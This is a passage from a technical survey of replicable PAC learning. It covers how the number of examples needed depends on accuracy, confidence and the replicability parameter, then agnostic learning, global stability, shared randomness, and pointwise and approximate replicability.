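To find the exponent of log M, Zhang places m such rows side by side and returns to the cells. Given a sample, each cut could be anywhere between the nearest examples on either side. If we draw a second target at random from all those that fit the sample, the learner receives the same data for both, so they usually have the same canonical output. This second draw replaces the random step on the circles, and a theorem by Christer Borell replaces the eigenvalue count. Under the normal distribution, when every point moves by a small random amount, half-spaces lose the fewest points among all sets of a given probability. Even half-spaces lose too many points if they are as small as accuracy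 requires. For rows of about √m/ρ points, this gives a lower bound of order m^(3/2)/(αρ). Since log M is only m times a logarithm, the exponent 3/2 is the best possible. The class has VC dimension m, so the same calculation also limits how much a bound in terms of v can be improved under a known marginal.

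## How does the cost depend on accuracy, confidence and replicability?

Of the three parameters, the replicability ρ usually has the largest effect on the number of examples needed. When a learner does not know the marginal, halving ρ can require four times as many examples. For the hardest finite classes, halving the allowed error α requires twice as many, and reducing the failure probability β requires very few more.

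### A single switch costs 1/ρ²

The factor 1/ρ² appears even when an algorithm has only two possible answers. Suppose a test must decide whether a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 − τ or 1/2 + τ. For τ = 0.1, checking whether more than half of 231 flips are heads gives the right answer with probability at least 99%, by Hoeffding's inequality. If the probability of heads lies strictly between the two values, either answer is acceptable, but a replicable test must still give the same answer in both runs.

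Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that this takes at least on the order of 1/(τ²ρ²) flips. Suppose a ρ-replicable test uses m flips and fails with probability at most 1/16, and the coin's bias p is drawn uniformly between 1/2 − τ and 1/2 + τ.

1. By Markov's inequality, there is a seed for which the test still answers correctly at each end of the range with probability at least 3/4, while two runs disagree with probability at most 4ρ on average over p. Fix this seed.
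2. Let A(p) be the probability that the test answers "1/2 + τ". It is at most 1/4 at the lower end of the range and at least 3/4 at the upper end, so it equals 1/2 somewhere in between.
3. The number of heads in m flips fluctuates by about √m, which hides changes in p smaller than about 1/√m. The slope of A is therefore at most of order √m, and A(p) stays between 1/3 and 2/3 over a stretch of length at least of order 1/√m.
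4. On this stretch, two runs disagree with probability 2A(p)(1 − A(p)), which is more than 4/9. A random p lies there with probability at least of order 1/(τ√m).

So ρ is at least of order 1/(τ√m), which means m is at least of order 1/(τ²ρ²). The seed can change where the algorithm switches from one answer to the other, but the algorithm must still switch somewhere.

A test with a random cut-off reaches this bound up to a constant. It uses the shared seed to pick a cut-off between 0.45 and 0.55, then compares the fraction of heads with it. With 10,000 flips of a fair coin, the fractions in two runs differ by about 0.0056 on average, so the cut-off falls between them about 5.6% of the time. Reducing this to 1% takes about 318,000 flips, almost 1,400 times as many as the ordinary test.

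Most of these flips are unnecessary if the test can stop early. After m flips, it needs to continue only if the fraction of heads is within about 1/√m of the cut-off. This happens with probability of order 1/(τ√m), so the stage with m flips adds only about √m/τ flips on average. The last stage has about 1/(τ²ρ²) flips, so the average total is of order 1/(τ²ρ). Hopkins and colleagues prove that no replicable test can have a lower average, up to a constant factor. Sample complexity measures the worst case, however, which still has the factor 1/ρ².

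### From a fixed ρ to any ρ

The cost need not grow faster than about 1/ρ², because any learner with a small fixed ρ can serve as a building block for more replicable ones. Take a learner that is 0.01-replicable. For at least 90% of seeds, it has a canonical output that it returns with probability at least 90%. Impagliazzo and colleagues use this as follows:

1. Draw k seeds, where k is of order log(1/β).
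2. For each seed, run the learner on N separate samples and record how often each classifier appears.
3. For each seed, draw a cut-off between 0.5 and 0.9 from the shared randomness. Return the classifier of the first seed for which some classifier's frequency exceeds the cut-off.

At most one classifier per seed can have a frequency above one half, so there is no choice to make among several. The two executions can disagree only if, for some seed, the cut-off falls between their two estimates of a frequency. These estimates differ by at most 1/√(2N) on average, and the cut-off has a range of length 0.4, so this happens with probability at most about 1.8/√N per seed. For k seeds together, the probability falls below ρ when N is about 3k²/ρ². If the original learner uses n examples, the total is of order

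n · log³(1/β)/ρ²,

up to further logarithmic factors. The coin shows that no general method can avoid the factor 1/ρ². For particular tasks a direct construction may still be cheaper, as with the 1/ρ rate for finite classes under a known marginal.

The repetition does not make the classifier more reliable. If a seed's majority classifier is inaccurate, the original learner fails at least half the time with that seed, so at most a fraction 2β of seeds have such a classifier. The search for frequent classifiers can also fail, with probability of order ρ. The new learner's failure probability is therefore of order β + ρ, which is too high for an application that tolerates some disagreement but almost no inaccurate classifiers.

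### Very small ρ under a known marginal

For a finite class and a known marginal, the cost eventually stops growing like a power of 1/ρ. Zhang proves that when ρ is at most 1/(16M²), the hardest classes of at most M hypotheses need on the order of

(M·log(1/ρ) + log(1/β))/α

examples. A learner can reach this rate without any seed. A simplified version of the construction works as follows:

1. Link two hypotheses if they disagree with probability less than α/(2M). The links divide the class into groups. A chain inside a group has fewer than M links, so any two members of a group disagree with probability less than α/2.
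2. Choose one representative of each group before seeing any data.
3. Find the first hypothesis in a fixed order that fits the whole sample, and return the representative of its group.

Two runs agree if both find a hypothesis in the target's group. Every hypothesis outside this group disagrees with the target with probability at least α/(2M), so it fits all n examples with probability at most e^(−αn/(2M)). Summing over at most M hypotheses, each run finds one outside the group with probability at most ρ/2 once n reaches (2M/α)·ln(2M/ρ). When ρ ≤ 1/(16M²), this logarithm is at most 1.5 times ln(1/ρ). Zhang's version uses longer links where hypotheses are crowded, which removes the extra ln M for larger ρ as well.

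The class provides only finitely many targets, so the coin argument does not rule out this learner. Under a known marginal, any two different groups are at least some fixed distance apart, whereas a coin's bias can be arbitrarily close to the value at which the output switches.

The row of thresholds from the previous section shows why a seed cannot help much at such a small ρ. With M − 1 points in the row, the targets on either side of a change in the canonical output differ at only one point, which has probability about α/M. A sample misses this point with probability about e^(−αn/M). The learner then receives the same data for both targets, so two runs must often give different outputs for at least one of them. Different seeds can put the change at different places in the row, but this lowers the probability of disagreement for each target by at most a factor of about M. So n must be at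 least of order (M/α)·log(1/(Mρ)). For ρ ≤ 1/(16M²), this logarithm is at least half of log(1/ρ).

For classes with VC dimension at most 1, Zhang gives a single formula for all sizes of ρ. The worst-case number of examples under a known marginal is of order

(M·log(1 + 1/(Mρ)) + log(1/β))/α.

The first term is about 1/(αρ) when M is much larger than 1/ρ. When M is much smaller, the term grows only logarithmically in 1/ρ, because with so few targets to tell apart, seeing all the important points takes fewer examples than randomizing.

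These results do not apply to an unknown marginal, where the probabilities of the points can vary continuously and the number of examples needed for the hardest classes grows as 1/ρ² however small ρ becomes. For M = 10, α = 0.05, β = 0.001 and ρ = 10⁻⁶, Zhang's deterministic learner uses about 11,800 examples when it knows the marginal, while the hardest class with at most 10 hypotheses needs at least 22 million when the marginal is unknown. No deterministic learner is possible with an unknown marginal. Even for a domain of two points, one of which always has the label 0, Zhang shows that a learner needs at least (1 − 4β)/(2ρ) different seeds, or 498,000 for these values of β and ρ, no matter how many examples it has.

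### Confidence as a separate cost

An ordinary learner can reduce its failure probability β cheaply, since this adds only log(1/β)/α examples. In the earlier bounds for replicable learning, by contrast, a power of log(1/β) multiplied the entire sample size or appeared together with the factor 1/ρ². *Replicable Composition* shows how to separate the two costs. The method assigns the task of agreeing to one part of the data and the task of being reliable to another:

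1. Run a replicable learner with the stricter error limit α/2, replicability ρ/4 and failure probability ρ/4. Its output is the candidate.
2. Measure the candidate's error on fresh examples, and return the candidate if it mislabels less than a fraction 3α/4 of them.
3. Otherwise, run an ordinary learner on further fresh examples and return its classifier.

Assume that β is at most ρ, since otherwise the first step is already reliable enough. The test needs enough examples to accept any candidate with error at most α/2, and to reject any candidate with error at least α, with probability at least 1 − β/4 in each case. Estimates of such small errors fluctuate little, so of order log(1/β)/α examples are enough.

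The fallback in the third step is not replicable, but it runs too rarely to affect replicability much. Two executions with the same seed find different candidates with probability at most ρ/4. Their common candidate has error above α/2 with probability at most another ρ/4. If neither happens, each of the two tests rejects the candidate with probability at most ρ/4. The executions therefore return the same classifier with probability at least 1 − ρ.

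The output is inaccurate with probability below β. If the candidate has error at most α, the output can be inaccurate only if the ordinary learner fails, which happens with probability at most β/2. If the candidate has error above α, the output can be inaccurate only if the test wrongly accepts the candidate or the ordinary learner fails. These have probability at most β/4 and β/2, for a total of at most 3β/4.

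The first step needs the stricter limit. With a single limit α throughout, a candidate with error exactly α would pass in one execution and fail in the other about half the time. An error of at most α/2 is far enough below α for both tests to give the same result.

The total cost is that of the replicable learner with β replaced by ρ/4, plus

O( (v·log(1/α) + log(1/β))/α )

for the test and the ordinary learner. The following table shows what this does to three bounds by Bun and colleagues.

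| Class | Earlier bound | Bound with test and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Littlestone dimension d | Õ( d¹²·log³(1/β)/(α²ρ²) ) | Õ( d¹²/(α²ρ²) + log(1/β)/α ) |
| M hypotheses | O( (log² M + log(1/(ρβ)))·log³(1/ρ)/(αρ²) ) | O( (log² M + log(1/ρ))·log³(1/ρ)/(αρ²) + log(1/β)/α ) |
| Thresholds on N points | Õ( (log* N)³·log²(1/β)/(α²ρ²) ) | Õ( (log* N)³/(α²ρ²) + log(1/β)/α ) |

Since an ordinary learner also needs log(1/β)/α examples, the new term cannot be smaller in general. The same method turns the more recent Littlestone bound of about (d + log(1/β))²/(α²ρ²) into

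n = Õ( d²/(α²ρ²) + log(1/β)/α ).

The improvement comes with a larger constant, because replacing α by α/2 and ρ by ρ/4 multiplies 1/(α²ρ²) by 64. In the first row of the table, the method therefore lowers the bound only when log³(1/β) is more than about 64 times log³(4/ρ), which means β is below (ρ/4)⁴. For ρ = 0.1, this threshold is about 4 · 10⁻⁷. For finite classes, Zhang's learner already has a separate confidence term and needs no test.

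Private learners can't use this shortcut, because a non-private fallback would violate the privacy definition on the data sets where it runs, however unlikely they are. Replicability allows exceptions with total probability ρ, so a replicable learner can use a fallback that runs rarely enough. For private PAC learners, *Replicable Composition* describes a method that runs several copies and selects a good output, which multiplies the sample size by log(1/β).

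### 1/α or 1/α²?

The cost of accuracy depends on how much the relevant frequencies fluctuate. Hopkins and colleagues extend the coin bound to tests that separate any two biases p₀ < q₀ below one half. Such a test needs at least on the order of

q₀/(ρ²(q₀ − p₀)²)

flips. If both biases are close to one half and α/2 apart, this is of order 1/(α²ρ²). If they are α/2 and α, it is only of order 1/(αρ²), because rare events fluctuate less: an event with probability α has a frequency that varies by about √(α/n) instead of 1/√n. For α = 0.01, the formula gives 20,000/ρ² in the first case and 400/ρ² in the second.

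Realizable learning resembles the case of rare events, because a good hypothesis makes few mistakes and the learner has to distinguish error rates near 0 from error rates near α. For finite classes, the number of examples needed grows as 1/α, since Zhang's upper and lower bounds both contain this factor. The same is true for single points, where the random cut-off works even if the class is infinite. Every class with v ≥ 2 needs at least on the order of (v − 1)²/(αρ²) examples, so no method can improve on 1/α there.

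For Littlestone classes in general, the upper bound still contains 1/α², as do the bounds for thresholds in the table. The extra factor of 1/α appears because converting a private learner into a replicable one squares the sample size, including its factor of 1/α.

The conversion counts too many changes. Its condition ε√n ≈ ρ allows for a random walk in which every one of the n examples is a step. But in a learner that weighs hypotheses by their training errors, an example has an effect only if some plausible hypothesis mislabels it. For any one such hypothesis, this applies to about αn examples. If the walk really had only αn steps, the condition would be ε√(αn) ≈ ρ. For a private learner that needs n = C/(αε) examples, this gives

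n = C²/(αρ²).

The finite-class proofs achieve the factor 1/α by taking the small number of mistakes into account. Privacy limits how much one example can matter but not how many examples do, so a conversion for arbitrary private learners has to allow for all n examples mattering. Bun and colleagues note that their direct learner for finite classes has the factor 1/α, whereas the route through privacy gives 1/α².

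Another way to improve accuracy is boosting, which trains a rough learner repeatedly on reweighted data and takes a majority vote. The first replicable version, by Impagliazzo and colleagues, needs about 1/α rounds. The runs must agree in every round, so each round is allowed only about an α fraction of the permitted probability of disagreement. If the number of samples the rough learner needs grows as 1/ρ², each call needs about 1/α² times as many samples, and the total grows as 1/α⁴.

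*Replicable Composition* cites a newer boosting theorem that multiplies the number of examples by only about 1/α. Applying it to a learner that reaches some fixed accuracy with about d²/ρ² examples would give about d²/(αρ²). This suggests that the 1/α² factor in the Littlestone bounds comes from a weakness in the conversion rather than the problem itself, although the improved bounds in *Replicable Composition* still contain it.

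### Changing one parameter at a time

For finite classes, the dependence on all the parameters is explicit enough to compare their effects directly. The table gives sample sizes that suffice for an ordinary learner and for Zhang's learner under an unknown marginal. It starts from M = 2²⁰, α = ρ = 0.1 and β = 0.01 and changes one value at a time.

| Change | Ordinary learner | Replicable learner |
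|---|---|---|
| None | 185 | 25.1 million |
| α = 0.01 | 1,847 | 251 million |
| ρ = 0.01 | 185 | 2.51 billion |
| β = 0.001 | 208 | 25.1 million |
| M = 2⁴⁰ | 324 | 100 million |

Dividing ρ by 10 requires ten times as many examples as dividing α by 10, and far more than squaring the number of hypotheses. The change in β has no effect, because agreement already requires far more examples than confidence. The Littlestone bound of about d²/(α²ρ²) depends equally on accuracy and replicability, so dividing either α or ρ by 10 multiplies it by 100.

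## What changes when no hypothesis fits the labels?

All the sample sizes in the previous section assume that some hypothesis in the class labels the data without error. In the agnostic case, there may be no such hypothesis, so the learner only has to come within α of the smallest error in the class. Replicable learning is still possible exactly when the Littlestone dimension d is finite, but it needs more examples, and learners without a shared seed become much less stable.

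### Two hypotheses of nearly equal error

The class containing only the all-0 and all-1 functions is trivial in the realizable case, because one example reveals the target. Now suppose that every example is the same point, labeled 1 with probability p. The all-0 function has error p and the all-1 function has error 1 − p. An ordinary learner returns the function that matches the majority label. For p = 0.501, the two errors are almost equal, and two samples of 1,000 examples have different majority labels about half the time.

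Without a shared seed, every other rule has the same problem. As with the coin in the first section, there is some p for which the learner labels the point 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Two independent runs then agree at most half the time.

Both runs use the shared seed to draw the same random cut-off, and each chooses between the two functions by comparing its fraction of 1s with that cut-off. The errors of the two functions differ by |2p − 1|, so for α = 0.1 either function is acceptable when p is between 0.45 and 0.55. The runs draw the cut-off from the middle of this range.

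This task is the coin test from the previous section, so it needs at least on the order of 1/(α²ρ²) examples. The same bound applies to every class with two or more hypotheses, since any two of them differ on some input.

For a class of M hypotheses, Bun and colleagues use their learner with a random limit on the training error and a random order of the hypotheses. In the realizable case, the limit lies slightly above 0. In the agnostic case, it must lie slightly above the smallest error in the class, which the learner has to estimate. It rounds this estimate on a randomly shifted grid, so that two runs usually start from the same value. The sample size becomes

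O( (log² M + log(1/(ρβ))) · log³(1/ρ) / (α²ρ²) ).

The bound is the same as in the realizable case, except that 1/α² replaces 1/α, because the error rates the learner compares may now be far from 0.

### Why infinite classes lose global stability

For realizable data, a finite d is enough for global stability, which means that a learner without a shared seed returns one particular accurate classifier with a probability η that does not depend on α. For arbitrary labels, *Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability* proves that only finite classes allow global stability. A finite class allows it because a learner that returns only members of the class has a list of at most M classifiers. Even the class of single points does not allow it, although d is 1 and a list of two classifiers is enough for realizable data.

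The proof shows that every infinite class can do slightly better than random guessing on any labelling of some large set of points. In the class of single points, for example, suppose that five points have the label 1 and many others have the label 0. No hypothesis fits. But suppose we draw a function at random:

- With probability 5/9, take the function that is 1 only at a random one of the five points.
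- With probability 4/9, take the all-1 function.

Each of the five points receives the label 1 with probability 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9, and each other point receives the label 0 with probability 5/9. Whatever the probabilities of the points, at least one of these functions must therefore have error at most 4/9. (The all-1 function is the negation of the all-0 function. The proof adds the negations of all hypotheses to the class, which at most doubles the length of the list a learner needs.)

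The argument for a general infinite class uses the labels +1 and −1. For every k, there are k hypotheses and k points on which the hypotheses give linearly independent lists of labels. Otherwise, the labels on some fixed set of fewer than k points would determine every hypothesis, and the class would be finite. Any pattern of labels on the k points is therefore a weighted sum of these lists. Flipping the sign of each negative weight and negating its hypothesis leaves this sum unchanged. Scaling the weights to sum to 1 then gives the probabilities for a random choice like the one above. The chosen function labels each of the k points correctly with probability at least 1/2 + γ/2, for some γ > 0 that depends on the k points.

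An agnostic learner with α = γ/2 must therefore return classifiers with error below 1/2 for every labelling and every weighting of the k points. By the earlier argument about regions on a sphere, there is a distribution for which such a learner returns more than k/2 different classifiers with noticeable probability. Since k can be arbitrarily large, no finite list is enough.

### Two weaker demands

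The advantage γ may shrink as k grows, so the proof does not rule out a learner whose η depends on α. *Stability and List-Replicability for Agnostic Learners* shows that such a learner exists exactly when d is finite. When d is infinite, no such learner exists even for realizable data, by the direct proof in the section on the VC dimension.

For finite d, the paper runs the realizable learner of Bun, Livni and Moran on the agnostic sample. Let h* be a hypothesis whose error is within α/2 of the smallest in the class, and suppose this error is at most 3/4. With probability at least 4^(−n), all n examples agree with h*. The learner then receives realizable data and returns its recurring classifier with the usual probability. This classifier disagrees with h* on at most a fraction α/2 of the examples that h* labels correctly, so its error is within α of the smallest. If every hypothesis has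 error at least 2/3, the all-0 or the all-1 function has lower error, so the final learner also returns each of these a third of the time.

The resulting η is tiny. If h* has error 0.1, a sample of 100 examples agrees with it about once in 38,000 attempts, and a sample of 1,000 does so with probability about 1.7 · 10⁻⁴⁶. η falls exponentially with the sample size, and a smaller α requires a larger sample.

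One could instead keep η fixed and consider only distributions for which the smallest error in the class is low, say at most 1%. The same paper shows that this does not help, because a learner can dilute any distribution with easy examples:

1. Pick a point x* and a label for it that infinitely many hypotheses share.
2. Replace each example in the sample by x* with this label, with probability 99%.
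3. Run the learner for low errors with accuracy α/100.

The hypotheses from step 1 make mistakes only on the remaining 1% of the data, so the smallest error among them is at most 1%. The recurring classifier must be right at x*, so its error on the original distribution is 100 times its error on the diluted one. Its error on the original distribution is therefore within α of that of the best of these hypotheses. Dilution does not change η, because η does not depend on the accuracy. The result would be a globally stable agnostic learner for an infinite class, which cannot exist.

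### How many random bits must two runs share?

The value of η, the highest probability of agreement that two runs can guarantee without a shared seed, also determines how long a shared seed has to be. *The Role of Randomness in Stability* (Hopkins and Moran, 2025) minimises the number of shared random bits instead of the number of examples. Two runs need log₂(1/η) shared bits, to within one bit, to agree more than half the time, and at most about log₂(1/η) + log₂(1/ρ) to be ρ-replicable.

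Fewer bits cannot be enough. With ℓ bits there are 2^ℓ seeds, and for each seed the learner returns at most one classifier with probability above 1/2. A learner without a seed could try every seed many times and return one of these majority classifiers. It would choose from at most 2^ℓ classifiers, so it would return at least one of them with probability about 2^(−ℓ) or higher.

The random cut-off on frequencies suggests why this number is also enough. About 1/η classifiers can have a frequency near η. If the gaps between possible cut-offs are large enough compared with the error in the estimates, each of these classifiers can interfere with only one cut-off. Choosing at random among 1/(ηρ) cut-offs therefore keeps the probability of disagreement near ρ. For the class of two constant functions, η is 1/2, so 8 bits are enough for ρ = 0.01.

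For agnostic learning of a class with VC dimension v and Littlestone dimension d, Hopkins and Moran give a learner that agrees more than half the time and uses

poly(d) + O(v · log(1/α))

shared bits, where poly(d) is a polynomial in d. The corresponding η shrinks only like a power of α, unlike in the construction that needs a sample without wrong labels. If d is infinite, no number of shared bits is enough for any α below 1/2. This extends the earlier impossibility result, which applied to an error of 1/16.

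This learner needs exp(poly(d)) examples, times a polynomial in 1/α and log(1/β). A polynomial number of examples is enough to make some classifier appear with probability η. Making two runs agree on it takes more, because a cut-off on such low frequencies requires very precise estimates. Correlated sampling needs far fewer examples, but its seed contains random functions from the whole set of possible classifiers, so the number of shared bits grows with the size of this set. Hopkins and Moran leave open whether a learner can keep both the number of examples and the number of shared bits low.

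### Trying every labelling

If the number of shared bits does not matter, the sample size can be polynomial in d. Bun and colleagues show how to turn any realizable replicable learner into an agnostic one by adapting a method that Hopkins, Kane, Lovett and Mahajan had developed for learning without a replicability requirement. Instead of waiting for a sample whose labels all agree with the best hypothesis, the new learner ignores the labels and tries every possibility:

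1. Draw n₀ unlabelled examples, where n₀ is the number the realizable learner needs for error α/4 and ρ = 1/4.
2. Label them in every way that the class allows. Run the realizable learner on each labelling, with each of O(log(1/β)) shared seeds, and put all the resulting classifiers on a list.
3. Measure their errors on fresh labelled examples, and discard every classifier whose error is more than α/2 above the lowest.
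4. Repeat these steps on independent samples, and replicably select a classifier that appears on many lists.

One of the labellings in step 2 matches the best hypothesis, so the realizable learner receives realizable data when run on it. For at least half of the seeds, the learner has a canonical output that it returns at least half the time, and this output is usually within α/4 of the best hypothesis. The same accurate classifier therefore appears on a constant fraction of the lists.

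Step 3 assumes that the realizable learner is proper. An improper learner could produce a different, unusually good classifier on each list, and the recurring classifier would then fail the comparison. Comparing the recurring classifier with the best hypothesis in the class avoids this problem but requires about v/α² labelled examples per list.

The number of labellings, Π, is much smaller than 2^(n₀) when v is small. For thresholds, 1,000 different points have only 1,001 possible labellings. In general, log Π is at most of order v·log n₀. The selection in step 4 takes about log² Π/ρ² lists, and each list takes n₀ + log Π/α² examples. For fixed β and up to logarithmic factors, the total is

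Õ( v²·n₀/ρ² + v³/(α²ρ²) ).

The realizable learner only has to work at ρ = 1/4, so the factor 1/ρ² comes entirely from the selection.

With the general bound for Littlestone classes, n₀ is about d²/α². This gives an agnostic learner with

n = Õ( v²d²/(α²ρ²) )

examples, which is at most d⁴/(α²ρ²). Bun and colleagues do not state a bound of this form, but it follows from their reduction and the more recent realizable bound. With their own realizable bound, the factor d² would be d¹². The power of d can probably be lower still, since Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer have a similar reduction for private learners, and one could convert the resulting private agnostic learner into a replicable one.

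As in the realizable case, this selection step requires a finite domain. On an infinite domain, the number of lists grows as a power of Π instead of log Π.

The reduction is also useful when the learner knows that the marginal belongs to a restricted family, because a realizable learner may then need few examples even if v is large or infinite. Since log Π is at most n₀, the agnostic learner needs at most about n₀³/(α²ρ²) examples. Bun and colleagues use this to obtain a similar reduction for private learning on finite domains. Earlier work had left the case of restricted marginals open.

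### Learning the signs of many biases

The factor v² in the upper bound is necessary. Bun and colleagues prove that every replicable agnostic learner for a class of VC dimension v needs at least on the order of v² examples, up to logarithmic factors, when α, β and ρ are small constants. For the class of all functions on v points, log₂ M equals v, so the bound is of order log² M. Larsen and colleagues proved the first bound of this kind for the realizable setting three years later, with exponent 3/2 instead of 2.

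The proof starts from a different task involving v coins with sides +1 and −1. Coin j has an unknown average pⱼ between −1 and 1, and each observation is one flip of every coin. The algorithm must guess the sign of each pⱼ. The penalty for a wrong guess is proportional to |pⱼ|, so coins that are almost fair hardly matter.

An agnostic learner can solve this task if each coin is matched to one of v points that the class shatters. Each labelled example is one of these points, chosen at random and labelled with an unused flip of its coin. The best hypothesis gives every point its more likely label, which is the sign of pⱼ. Each observation contains v flips, so m observations provide almost m·v labelled examples. So if replicable guessing requires about v observations, replicable agnostic learning requires about v² examples.

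To show that guessing requires this many observations, the proof draws each pⱼ uniformly between −1 and 1 and measures how strongly the guesses depend on the sample. For each coin, it subtracts the expected sum m·pⱼ from the sum of the m flips and multiplies the difference by the guess. Z is the total of these products over all coins.

1. If the guesses came from a separate sample, the contributions of the coins would mostly cancel. The average size of Z would be at most 2√(vm).
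2. If the guesses are accurate and come from the same sample, Z is at least 0.35v on average. An accurate guess must change from −1 to +1 as pⱼ increases, and it can do so only by responding to the flips.
3. A replicable algorithm usually makes the same guesses from a separate sample with the same seed. The two averages must therefore be comparable, so 0.35v is at most a constant times √(vm), and m is at least of order v.

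In the third step, even rare disagreements could change the average a lot, because Z can be as large as 2vm. The proof therefore first runs the algorithm repeatedly to make them much rarer, which introduces the logarithmic factors.

The number of examples a private agnostic learner needs for a finite class grows only linearly with log M. Converting a private learner into a replicable one must therefore square the sample size for the class of all functions on v points, up to logarithmic factors.

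Bun and colleagues left the dependence on α open. Zhang's later bound for realizable data applies here too, since an agnostic learner must also handle labels that some hypothesis fits. Together with the bound for two hypotheses, it shows that a class with v ≥ 2 needs at least on the order of

v²/(αρ²) + 1/(α²ρ²)

examples. For all functions on v points, the upper bound is about v²/(α²ρ²), so at most a factor of 1/α remains open, apart from logarithms.

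The sample complexity depends on v² because two runs must agree on all v points at once. For classes of finite VC dimension, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) studies a weaker requirement, that two runs agree with high probability at each fixed point.

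## When is the VC dimension enough again?

A replicable learner must output classifiers that are identical at every point of the domain across two runs, and it must do so without knowing the marginal distribution. If we drop either requirement, every class with finite VC dimension v becomes learnable again, including thresholds on the real line, and the Littlestone dimension d no longer matters.

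*Approximate Replicability in Learning* studies two ways to weaken the agreement and one way to tell both runs something about the marginal.

### Agreement at each fixed point

A learner A is ρ-pointwise replicable if, for every distribution and every fixed point x,

Pr[ A(S₁; r)(x) ≠ A(S₂; r)(x) ] ≤ ρ.

Here the point x is fixed before the samples and the seed are drawn. The two classifiers may differ somewhere in every pair of runs, as long as the points where they differ vary from pair to pair. The condition also covers points of probability zero, which will never appear in the learner's data.

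The ordinary threshold learner from the first section does not meet this condition. If the points are uniform between 0 and 1, a run with 47 examples gives label 1 to a point 0.0146 above the true cut about half the time, so two runs disagree about this point about half the time.

A vote among many ordinary learners removes the problem:

1. Run the ordinary learner on T separate samples.
2. Draw a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 from the shared seed.
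3. Give x the label 1 if at least a fraction r of the T classifiers do so.

For thresholds, the result is also a threshold. With T = 5,000 and r = 0.3, its cut is the 1,500th smallest of the 5,000 cuts. A second run also takes the 1,500th smallest of its own cuts, which is usually close to the first run's result but almost never equal to it.

At a fixed point x, the share of votes for label 1 behaves like the fraction of heads in T coin flips, with r as the random cut-off, so two runs disagree about x with probability at most 1/√(2T). This bound equals ρ when T = 1/(2ρ²), which is 5,000 for ρ = 0.01. The bound does not depend on the size of the domain or the marginal distribution.

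The learner returns one of the T cuts, so its output is accurate if all of them are. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, each cut fails with probability at most β/T if its sample has 132 examples. A total of 660,000 examples is therefore enough for any distribution on the real line, whereas full replicability there is impossible with any finite number.

### Votes in other classes

For most classes, the voting rule can return a function that none of the T learners produced, and its error may be much higher than theirs. An anonymous reviewer of *Approximate Replicability in Learning* found an example. Two points have probability 1/2 each, and both are always labeled 1. The class has two hypotheses, each wrong at a different point, so the smallest error is 1/2. An ordinary learner returns either hypothesis about equally often, so about half of the learners vote for label 1 at each point. If r is above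 1/2, both points receive the label 0, and the error is 1.

Averaged over r, the error is no higher than the average error of the T classifiers, because a point with a share p of the votes for label 1 receives that label with probability p, just as it would from one of the T classifiers chosen at random. The hard part is making the error low for nearly every seed.

*Approximate Replicability in Learning* solves this with a separate random number r(x) for every point. If every point has a small probability, the errors at different points average out, and the total stays close to its mean. Points with a probability above about α² can still upset the total, so the learner handles them directly. It identifies them with a random cut-off on their frequency and uses the replicable coin test to find the more common label of each. That test takes about 1/(α²ρ²) labels per point, and a point of probability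 α² appears only once in 1/α² examples. The whole method therefore needs

Õ( v/(α²ρ²) + 1/(α⁴ρ²) )

examples in the agnostic case.

### The optimal pointwise rate

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* shows that the second term is unnecessary. For every class with v ≥ 1 on a finite or countable domain, and all α, β and ρ below 1/10, the required number of examples is of order

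(v/ρ² + log(1/β))/α².

The learner again takes a vote among about 1/ρ² ordinary learners. It then uses the shared seed to place each point x at a random position on a circle of circumference 1. It labels x as 1 while x is inside an arc whose length is the fraction of learners that voted 1 on x. As the circle makes one full turn, the labels change, producing a family of classifiers whose average error equals that of the vote. Some classifier in the family must therefore do at least as well as the average.

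As the circle turns, the learner adds up how much each classifier improves on the average error, plus a small allowance of order α. It then chooses a random moment among those at which this running total reaches a new high. The total must be rising at such a moment, so the classifier there exceeds the average error by at most the allowance. Small changes in the data shift the distribution of these moments only slightly, and the two runs use the same random number to choose one. Taking the best moment on a validation sample would be unstable, since many moments may be nearly tied.

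For points with a clear majority label, the learner moves the votes towards that label before it turns the circle, which keeps the total error on these points low at every moment. A final test with a rarely used fallback, like the one in *Replicable Composition*, separates the number of samples needed for confidence from the number needed for agreement.

The domain must be countable because the method draws an independent random number for every point, and with uncountably many points the error of the resulting classifier may not be well defined. Data that a computer can store always satisfies this condition, since there are only countably many finite strings. For uncountable domains, *Approximate Replicability in Learning* gives a learner that uses the same random number for all points within a vote and repeats the vote about log(1/β)/α times, with a different number each time. At least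 one of the resulting classifiers is then almost certainly accurate, and both runs select the same position on the list. This takes about v/(α⁷ρ⁴) examples.

To see where the term v/ρ² comes from, take v equally likely points that the class shatters, and let the label of each be a coin flip with a bias of order α. At each point, a pointwise replicable learner performs a replicable coin test, which takes on the order of 1/(α²ρ²) flips. Each point receives a fraction 1/v of the examples, so n must be of order v/(α²ρ²).

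In the realizable case, the optimal rate for large v is about v/(αρ²), up to logarithmic factors.

### Agreement on most of the distribution

A learner is (ρ, γ)-approximately replicable if, with probability at least 1 − ρ, its two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction γ of the distribution. When some hypothesis fits the labels, this adds almost nothing to the sample complexity, because two classifiers that each have error at most γ/2 disagree on at most a fraction γ.

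With noisy labels, two equally good classifiers can disagree on many points. Suppose the points are uniform between 0 and 1, the labels are 0 below 0.2 and 1 above 0.8, and every label in between is a fair coin flip. Every cut between 0.2 and 0.8 then has the same error, 0.3. The cut with the fewest training errors falls at a random place in this range. Two runs of a learner that returns this cut therefore disagree on about 24% of the points on average, however large the samples are.

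For thresholds, *Approximate Replicability in Learning* solves this by having both runs agree on a cut's rank instead of its position. Each run sorts its own sample, divides it into about 3/α groups of equal size, and uses the boundaries between groups as candidate cuts. Cuts with the same rank in the two runs are close to each other, so they have nearly the same error. Exponential weights and correlated sampling then let both runs choose the same rank. This takes about 1/γ² + 1/(α²ρ²) examples, again for any distribution on the real line.

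For general classes, one can use a pointwise replicable learner with ργ in place of ρ. The average share of disputed points is then at most ργ, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds γ with probability at most ρ. But this takes about v/(α²ρ²γ²) examples. With an independent random number for each point, the disagreements at different points are also independent, so their total rarely exceeds its average by much. A vote among about 1/γ² learners is then enough, which reduces the bound to

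Õ( v/(α²γ²) ) + terms that do not depend on v.

The paper also proves a lower bound of about v/(α²(ρ + γ)²), which matches the term with v when ρ and γ are equal.

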